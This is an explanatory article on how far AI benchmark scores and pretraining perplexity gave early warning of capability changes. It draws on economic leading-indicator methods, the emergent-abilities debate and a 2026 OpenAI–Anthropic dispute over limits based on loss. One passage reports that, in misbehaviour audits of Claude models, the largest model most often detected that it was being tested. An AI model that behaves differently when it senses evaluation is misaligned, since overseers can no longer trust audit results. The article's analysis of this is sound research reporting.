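# How far ahead AI benchmarks signalled real changes in capability

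## What counts as early warning from a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or visual puzzles, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and developers publish scores on several of them when they release a new model. People outside the companies also read these scores for early warning. If a benchmark measures the right ability, its scores should start to rise before AI systems do something new in the world, giving people who follow it time to prepare.

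Some developers have written the hope of early warning into policy. One wrote in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that identifying early warning signs of hazardous capabilities is "crucial" and that common public benchmarks are "excellent tools". The reviewers scored the framework 0% on whether it stated its thresholds in numbers. Without numerical thresholds, nobody can determine afterwards whether or when the warning came.

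### Building and scoring a test

The US defence research agency DARPA gave benchmarking its modern form in the late 1980s. Researchers had promised machine translation and computer vision within months or years and had not delivered, so the agency needed a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress. It set concrete problems, published data for building a solution, and scored entrants on examples they had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes this history and lists four parts of such a test: a problem, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, in which a program must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

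A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the score alone supports only an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Even that estimate holds only if the test questions were kept out of the model's training, are a random sample of their kind, and are numerous enough. Claims about the model's programming ability in general, or about how dangerous it is, need further evidence.

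A model that guesses on a test with two answer options per question gets about half the questions right, so the test's usable range starts at 50%, and a fifth of the way up that range is 60%. The top of the range may be below 100% because some questions are faulty. The same model can also look weak or strong depending on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget.

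### The S-curve and its two ends

The questions in a benchmark differ in difficulty, but only within limits. While models are too weak for nearly all of them, progress hardly shows. Once ability reaches the range where most of the questions lie, scores climb fast, and at the end only the hardest and the faulty questions remain. If ability grows steadily, the best score so far therefore traces a flattened S over time. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

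score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are measured here on the same scale, in arbitrary units. A model three units below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 5%, and a model two units below it scores about 12%. A model level with the benchmark scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%. The same one-unit gain in ability therefore adds 7 points near the bottom of the score range and 23 points in the middle.

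Real benchmarks follow this shape only loosely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted two kinds of S-curve and a straight line to the record of best scores so far on each of five benchmarks. An S-curve fitted best on three of them: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The straight line fitted better on the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Each record had only seven to ten points, and most of the differences in fit were small; the S-curve was clearly better only on GPQA Diamond. One fitted curve levelled off at 104%, an impossible score. The S-curve is therefore a sensible default, but a poor way to estimate dates to the month.

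Its lower end produces the floor effect, where scores stay near zero while the underlying ability improves. In the formula above, a model that advances from five units below the benchmark to three units below it raises its score from 0.7% to 4.7%, a gain that an observer could easily put down to lucky guesses. The upper end produces saturation, where the best models score so near the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

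In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance observed on it. To measure how distinguishable the top models are, they divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by the statistical error of that gap. They then used the result, *R*, to calculate an index, exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1. On a test of 10,000 questions with a top score of 90%, the index would be about 0.82 if the fifth model scored 88% and 0.47 if it scored 86%.

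Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. However, when the study analysed many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

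The index is limited as a warning because it measures how close together the leading models' scores are, not how high they are. Five models stuck at 30% could get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, and concede that the available data seldom separate it cleanly from saturation. The 29 may therefore include tests on which models were stuck. A simple threshold at 90% of the usable range avoids this confusion but ignores statistical error.

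New benchmarks matter most for early warning, because a test that saturates within two years is useful for this only briefly. Some last longer, such as GPQA, which experts wrote in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, says it took about two years to saturate.

### Signal date, criterion event and lead time

A benchmark's lead time is the interval from its signal date to a criterion event. The signal date is the day the published score of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, first passes 20% of the benchmark's usable range. The criterion event is the dated real-world change used to judge the benchmark, such as the first AI proof of a famous open problem. A benchmark is leading if it moves before the event, coincident if it moves at the same time, and lagging if it moves afterwards, in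 which case its lead time is negative.

The 20% mark for the signal and the 90% mark for saturation are conventions, but the choice of marks has a large effect on the measured lead time. In an invented example, the best score on a benchmark with a usable range of 0 to 100% is 2% at the start, 5% after 6 months, 22% after 12, 60% after 18 and 91% after 24. The table gives the lead time for an event at month 30, and for the same event at month 15.

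| Mark | First reading above it | Lead, event at month 30 | Lead, event at month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Month 12 | 18 months | 3 months |
| 50% | Month 18 | 12 months | −3 months |
| 90% | Month 24 | 6 months | −9 months |

The benchmark leads the later event by 6 to 18 months, depending on the score threshold used, but whether it leads or lags the earlier event depends on the threshold. The scores are also six months apart, so the score may have passed 20% at any time between months 6 and 12. A difference of a few months between two benchmarks means little when scores are this infrequent.

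### Hits, misses and false alarms

A benchmark that signals a change far ahead on one occasion may do so by luck. Economists who study financial crises use a stricter test. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set a threshold for each of several economic indicators and treat any reading beyond it as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. A signal followed by a crisis in that window is a hit, a signal with no crisis is a false alarm, and a crisis with no signal is a miss. A low threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms, so they chose thresholds that balance misses against false alarms.

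Counting hits alone can make an indicator look much better than it is. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) applied the method to 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. One indicator, the gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates, gave a signal before every banking crisis for which data existed. But it signalled so often that a crisis followed only 15.6% of its signals, 3.7 percentage points above the ordinary chance of a crisis. The real exchange rate is the better indicator to watch, even though it gave a signal before only 52% of the banking crises, because a crisis followed 24% of its signals, 14.1 points above the ordinary chance.

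AI benchmarks resemble the interest-rate gap. The best scores on nearly all the well-known benchmarks have risen, so almost any event will have come after a rise in at least one of them. False alarms are also hard to establish unless a time limit is set in advance, because a believer can always say the event is still coming. A benchmark is noisy if its movements bear little relation to later changes in the world, however many events it appeared to predict.

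*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that decision-makers use indicators to organise a continuing assessment, rather than as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already crossed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, such as passing professional examinations and saturating tests that were meant to last for years.

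### Warning and ruling out

People use unsaturated benchmarks in two ways, and different errors matter in each. The first is to treat a rising score as a warning. A false alarm then wastes money and attention and somewhat reduces credibility, while a miss means that help comes late. The second is to treat a low score as evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous, so that a developer releases it or a regulator approves its release. A miss is the more serious error in this case, because the decision depends entirely on the absence of a signal.

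It is harder for a benchmark to rule out a capability than to warn of one. A rise from 5% to 30% is informative even if the testers made little effort, but a score of 5% is reassuring only if a determined user could not have got much more out of the same model. There is also a floor effect, because a score near zero looks the same whether the ability is years away or one model away. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises a newer problem, which is that tests before release put no upper bound on what AI systems can do if the systems can improve at a task through repeated attempts after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that test conditions always differ to some degree from real use, so benchmarks fail to capture risks in new domains and tasks.

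Once models reach top scores on a test, their results no longer provide reassurance. A top score does not prove danger either, because a model may do everything the test asks and still fail at the real task. Some tests of AI research ability are already saturated in this way.

### Why looking back misleads

The first problem is hindsight. Someone who already knows which events took place can search dozens of benchmarks for one that rose at a convenient time, or define the event so that it follows the rise by a convenient interval. Economists had a similar problem with the US Index of Leading Economic Indicators, a composite meant to anticipate recessions. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2004) recounts that Diebold and Rudebusch showed in 1991 that the index performed well in its revised, historical form but did not improve forecasts when they used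 only the data available at the time. Economists who later held the composition of the index constant did find an improvement in real time, so the index had some value, but its record looked better in retrospect than it had at the time. The matching precaution for benchmarks is to use the scores developers originally published, dated to when they published them.

Habit, price, law and distrust can also delay the adoption of an ability that AI already has. Epoch AI's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A benchmark will therefore seem to have a longer lead if the criterion event is widespread use than if it is the first demonstration. Either choice is acceptable, but the two kinds of lead time should not be ranked together.

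Laboratories see benchmark scores before the public does. If a company tests a model internally and publishes the result months later, only the company has the warning during those months, and the public signal date is that much later. The event itself can also be hidden because, as Epoch AI observes, the most consequential AI research and development takes place inside frontier companies, where outsiders can see only part of the work.

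The problem most likely to mislead is that any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between its capability measure and release date across 757 models, and notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. A benchmark whose scores rose from 2022 to 2026 will also correlate with AI revenue, the number of AI-written proofs and the electricity consumption of data centres.

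One safeguard is to remove the trend in scores over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line, which shows whether the model was good for its date. Release date alone explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. Removing the trend lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, so the benchmarks share something besides the trend, at least among the 19 models with complete data. However, some of the trend may remain, because a straight line does not fit an S-curve perfectly.

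A single event has no trend to subtract, so the benchmark is compared with a forecast based on dates alone. A long lead time has little value if everyone already expected the event at about that time. The invented benchmark from earlier passed 20% at month 12, and the event came at month 30. At month 12, a forecaster who knew only the dates of earlier milestones in the field might have guessed month 33, while a colleague who also followed the benchmark might have guessed month 31. The benchmark had a lead time of 18 months, but it reduced the forecast error by only two months, from three to one.

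### How economists test a leading indicator

Economists have formal tests for this kind of added value. The best known carries the name of Clive Granger and asks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past already gives. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) sets it out as an equation, which for two past periods reads:

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·x(t−1) + b₂·x(t−2) + error

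Here *y* might be monthly industrial output and *x* new orders for machinery. If the *b* terms jointly differ from zero by more than chance allows, *x* leads *y*. The test shows that *x* moves first, but not that it causes *y*, since orders and output may both respond to interest rates, with orders falling sooner. The standard form of the test also requires series without a persistent trend, because any two rising lines correlate.

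An indicator can fail even after decades of use. The Conference Board, a US business research group, bases its Leading Economic Index on ten components, including building permits, stock prices and weekly hours in manufacturing. On average, the index turns about seven months before the US economy does. It signals a recession only when most of the components are weakening and the index has fallen by more than 4.4% over six months (*About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*, 2024). Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, reported that the Conference Board expected a recession to begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023, based on the index. None came, and in February 2024 the group announced that the index no longer signalled one. Anyone could identify this false alarm because the rule, the forecast and the date were all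 on record.

No one appears to have published a comparable lead-lag analysis of AI benchmarks, partly because an event such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture happens only once, whereas recessions recur and output is measured every month. The nearest attempt at an alarm system is a simulation in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably detected a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months. The simulation covered only changes in benchmark scores, and did not test whether or when real-world changes would follow.

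### Predictive validity

Most research on the value of AI benchmarks examines predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. This can be measured without dates. A university entrance examination has predictive validity only if applicants with higher marks go on to get better degrees, however carefully the examiners wrote the questions.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that require the same kind of reasoning. They gave 23 openly available models four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday reasoning and eight tasks that use such reasoning in a richer setting, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of a character's false beliefs. To see what the benchmarks added, they predicted each model family's results from those of the other families,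 first using only model size and some unrelated tests, then adding the common-sense scores. The added scores consistently improved predictions for the false-belief task and for one about physically plausible stories, but helped little or not at all with sarcasm. Versions of the benchmarks with bad questions removed or reworded predicted no better than the originals.

Studies of this kind can also use dates, but they seldom do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a single snapshot of a leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them about economically useful work. A statistical analysis of how the scores vary together did not show those four to be a distinct ability, but the full set of benchmarks still carried predictive information that a single overall index missed. Both studies predict test results from other test results. Checks against what happens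 after release are much rarer. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that researchers seldom validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent.

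## Perplexity and sudden jumps in ability

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike most benchmarks, it has no floor effect, so even among very weak models, a slightly better one has a slightly lower perplexity. This makes it the natural candidate for the earliest signal of new abilities, provided that better prediction leads to them regularly enough for an observer to forecast them.

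### The measure and its trend

Speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take a text from outside the training data and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. The average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss:

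loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then gives "like" 0.40 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, the loss, is 2.61, which gives a perplexity of 13.6, about the same as choosing at random among 14 equally likely words. A better model that gives the three words 0.10, 0.50 and 0.04 has a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of 7.9. Neither model is likely to pick "chocolate" as its best guess, so a test that asked for the missing last word would probably score both at zero, even though the better model has a lower loss.

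Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When developers quote a model's perplexity, they normally mean the base model's.

Loss falls with remarkable regularity as developers spend more computing power on pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law. With the size of the model and the amount of text well matched to the budget, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. The loss cannot fall to zero, however, because text contains things that no reader could guess, such as a stranger's telephone number. Later versions of the law add a constant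 for this:

loss(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

Here *C* is training compute, *c* is the unavoidable part of the loss, and *a* and *b* are fitted to results from small models. In a made-up example, *c* is 1.7, the rest of the loss starts at 1.0, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by a fifth. The total then falls from 2.70 to 2.50 and then to 2.34. Each increase helps less than the one before, and a model whose loss is close to *c* can barely improve. Perplexity can therefore saturate in principle, though nobody knows *c* for a real body of text.

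With this law, a developer can estimate the loss of a large model before training it, but can't tell from the estimate which tasks the model will be able to do.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Research in 2022 suggested that abilities might be unpredictable even when loss was predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one of the paper's examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved abruptly at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations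 or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules create most of the sudden jumps in ability. Many of the tasks require several correct steps, and the rules give credit only for a perfect answer. If a task has 20 steps and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

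| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Improving accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the all-or-nothing score by 11 points, while the slightly smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 70 points. The score passes 20%, the threshold for a signal date, only when accuracy per step reaches 0.92. On a five-step version of the same task, it would pass 20% at an accuracy of 0.72, so with the same steady improvement, a benchmark of shorter tasks would reach its signal date much earlier.

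Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of an answer were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth slope. With more test questions, even the small models scored measurably above zero. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

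Much of this reply has held up, and Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that on some tasks the loss on correct answers improved while accuracy stayed flat. But the original observation still matters to anyone who wants a warning, because success in practice is often all-or-nothing too. A program with 19 correct steps and one wrong one usually does not run. The practical change can therefore be abrupt even if the underlying ability grows smoothly, and a smoother score helps only those who chose to track it beforehand and know the value at which the task becomes feasible.

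Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at guessing level until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous scoring rules. On multiple-choice tests, a model's loss on the right answers can also improve while its choices stay the same. The score depends on how the probability of the right option compares with those of the wrong ones, and a model can raise all of them at once.

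### Attempts to see a jump coming

OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction while it was training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted the large model's final loss accurately. It then tried the harder task of predicting an ability, the score on the short programming problems of HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was:

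average of −ln(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication in the 20-step example into addition. At accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 per step, the negative logarithm of the success rate is 2.11, 1.03 and 0.20, or 20 times the value for a single step. The abrupt rise in the success rate becomes a more gradual curve, which results from small models can help to fit.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast it published, for a group of 23 problems, was close to GPT-4's result. The predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, since a pass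 rate of zero has no logarithm, so it could not have forecast an ability that those models lacked entirely. The forecast also gave the public no warning, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and OpenAI published the forecast together with the model in March 2023.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) tried to predict abilities that models did not yet show. They took models that could only guess at a task and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a lower level of general ability than models that had seen only a few examples in their prompt, and more training examples lowered that level further. They repeated this with different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the shift, and extended it back to the point of no fine-tuning data to predict how good a base model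 must be before the ability appears without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, a common-sense test and a test of grammatical judgement, all of which larger models could already do. In some cases, they could use the small models to predict correctly whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, that is one year of warning, while the thousandfold range of OpenAI's forecast is about five years. The shorter-range method is arguably more useful, because it applies to tasks on which current models score no better than chance. Both methods require someone to pick the right task in advance, as do attempts to predict such abilities from other benchmarks.

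### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity as a basis for limits on AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that training better predictors of text drives most progress in AI and that all developers should therefore report the measure. He also released the scores of OpenAI's own base models on a sample of its internal code. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These are log-perplexities, since perplexity itself cannot be lower than 1. The best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models give the correct next token has therefore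 risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pachocki's case, as 机器之心 summarises it, rests largely on early warning. A single number covers a broad range of abilities, does not saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and may reveal progress towards untested abilities. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the measure in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it the "closest approximation of model IQ" but, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance.

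*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the published loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The cause of the break is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is an artefact of measurement. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

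A model's training data also affect its loss on any particular text, whatever its general ability. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used scores on ten easy benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different collections of text. Newer models have seen more code, so their loss on code could overstate their general ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this worry. It measured openly available models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relation between perplexity and ability.

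### Anthropic's reply and the reasoning models

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling and later co-founded Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

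Reasoning models are a test of this objection. Developers train them, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, as a preview in September 2024. The table compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Each company measures loss on its own data, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

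| Model | Release | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A falling loss is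 therefore a reason to expect stronger models, but a flat loss is not a reason to expect that capabilities have stopped improving.

Other evidence fits this reading. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss shows no matching change until almost two years later. thezvi observes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come after pretraining. o3's jump on the ARC-AGI puzzles also came in this period. nostalgebraist (2024), in the still-updated comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale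 reinforcement learning later.

Ivanov estimated how much progress in capability is not explained by lower loss. He predicted the capability index of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. The models were released from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened with no improvement in perplexity. The share at the leading companies is unknown.

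Pachocki had acknowledged the gap, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the gap serious for another reason. They think it plausible that post-training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher from today's base models. If so, the most important change in capability could occur without any change in loss. They still favour a limit as part of a larger set of rules.

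Kaplan's other two objections apply more to limits based on loss than to warnings based on it. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training ends, because customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. A company has less motive to manipulate the number if the result has no consequences for it.

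The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

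In 2026 loss and ability have moved together more closely. 机器之心 gives the loss and an ability index for seven Anthropic models from Fable 5 onwards, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. But all seven improved over the same few months, so release date alone would order most of the pairs correctly.

At OpenAI, the capability index has accelerated much less than the decline in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from longer outputs. The drop in loss since February may be an early signal of a jump in ability, or a false alarm.

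Perplexity has no agreed lower limit, so the 20% and 90% marks do not apply to it. The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest sudden change in ability in the period OpenAI's figures cover, so this section uses it as the criterion event.

| | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Release | 1977 as a measure; 22 November 2026 for OpenAI's series |
| Signal date | Undefined; OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026 |
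| Saturation date | None so far |
| Criterion event | Preview release of o1, September 2024 |
| Lead time | None; loss missed the event |

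## Forecasts from many benchmarks combined

Perplexity did not signal the arrival of reasoning models, and a single benchmark is informative only while the best models score between its floor and its ceiling. Researchers have therefore combined many benchmarks, so that harder tests can still distinguish models after easier ones saturate. Some use the combined scores to predict how stronger models will do on a hard task. Others convert the scores into a capability index and track how fast the highest value rises.

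### How an observational scaling law works

Each scaling law for loss describes one family of models, which a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. These laws do not apply to other families, because some developers get far more ability out of the same compute. The data for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) include an example. BLOOM, an openly available model from 2022, took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train and answers 31% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family took less than a quarter as much compute and answers 44% correctly.

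A separate curve for each family is not much better, since most families contain only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues instead measured ability from benchmark scores, which let them pool all the families. They used compute only to compare models within a family. They call the result an observational scaling law because it relies on observations of existing models and requires no new training.

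The method starts from a table of scores, with a row for each of 77 base models from 21 families and a column for each of eight benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and several tests of common sense.

The next step is principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table in fewer columns. It finds the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. These sums are called components. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the models and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as all eight scores. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

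Within a family, each component *S* rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

S = θ · log C + ν

The slope θ and the level ν differ between families. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within a family.

Finally, an S-curve links the components to the hard task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

The method's central assumption is that the weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so two models with the same components should do equally well on the hard task, regardless of who trained them or how much compute the training took.

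In an invented example with one component, weak models with *S* between 0.5 and 1.5 succeed at a task 2% to 12% of the time, and the curve that fits them best is 1 / (1 + e^−(2S − 5)). For a model with *S* = 3, the curve predicts a success rate of 73%. A family that gains one unit of *S* from each tenfold increase in compute needs about a 32-fold increase to get from 1.5 to 3. A less efficient family that gains 0.75 units from each tenfold increase needs a 100-fold increase.

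### Tests on emergent and agent tasks

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of the other 30. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported emergent abilities: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made prediction harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing GSM8K from the table, because scores on that school mathematics test come close to measuring arithmetic directly.

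With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The weak models, some only slightly better than guessing, were enough to predict roughly where the stronger models' scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions from training compute alone had a much higher mean squared error, and predictions from model size were worse still. To check that this did not depend on the cutoff they chose, Ruan and colleagues varied the share of held-out models from 60% to 5%. Predictions from the three components had a much lower total error than those from compute or size in seven of eight comparisons.

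Compute did better when the target was an average over many tasks. It predicted the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, reasonably well, possibly because averaging removes much of the noise. Forecasts from the components also failed in some cases. On a task about transcribing words into phonetic symbols, they predicted the rise in scores but not its shape, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

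Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, are closer to work outside a test. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of them, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. They accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both and Claude 2's score on AgentBench from models that scored at least ten points lower. HumanEval scores carried a large weight in the predictions for both collections, which suggests that programming ability matters for agents in general. But these are only three predictions, and nobody could compare them with forecasts based on compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how much they had used.

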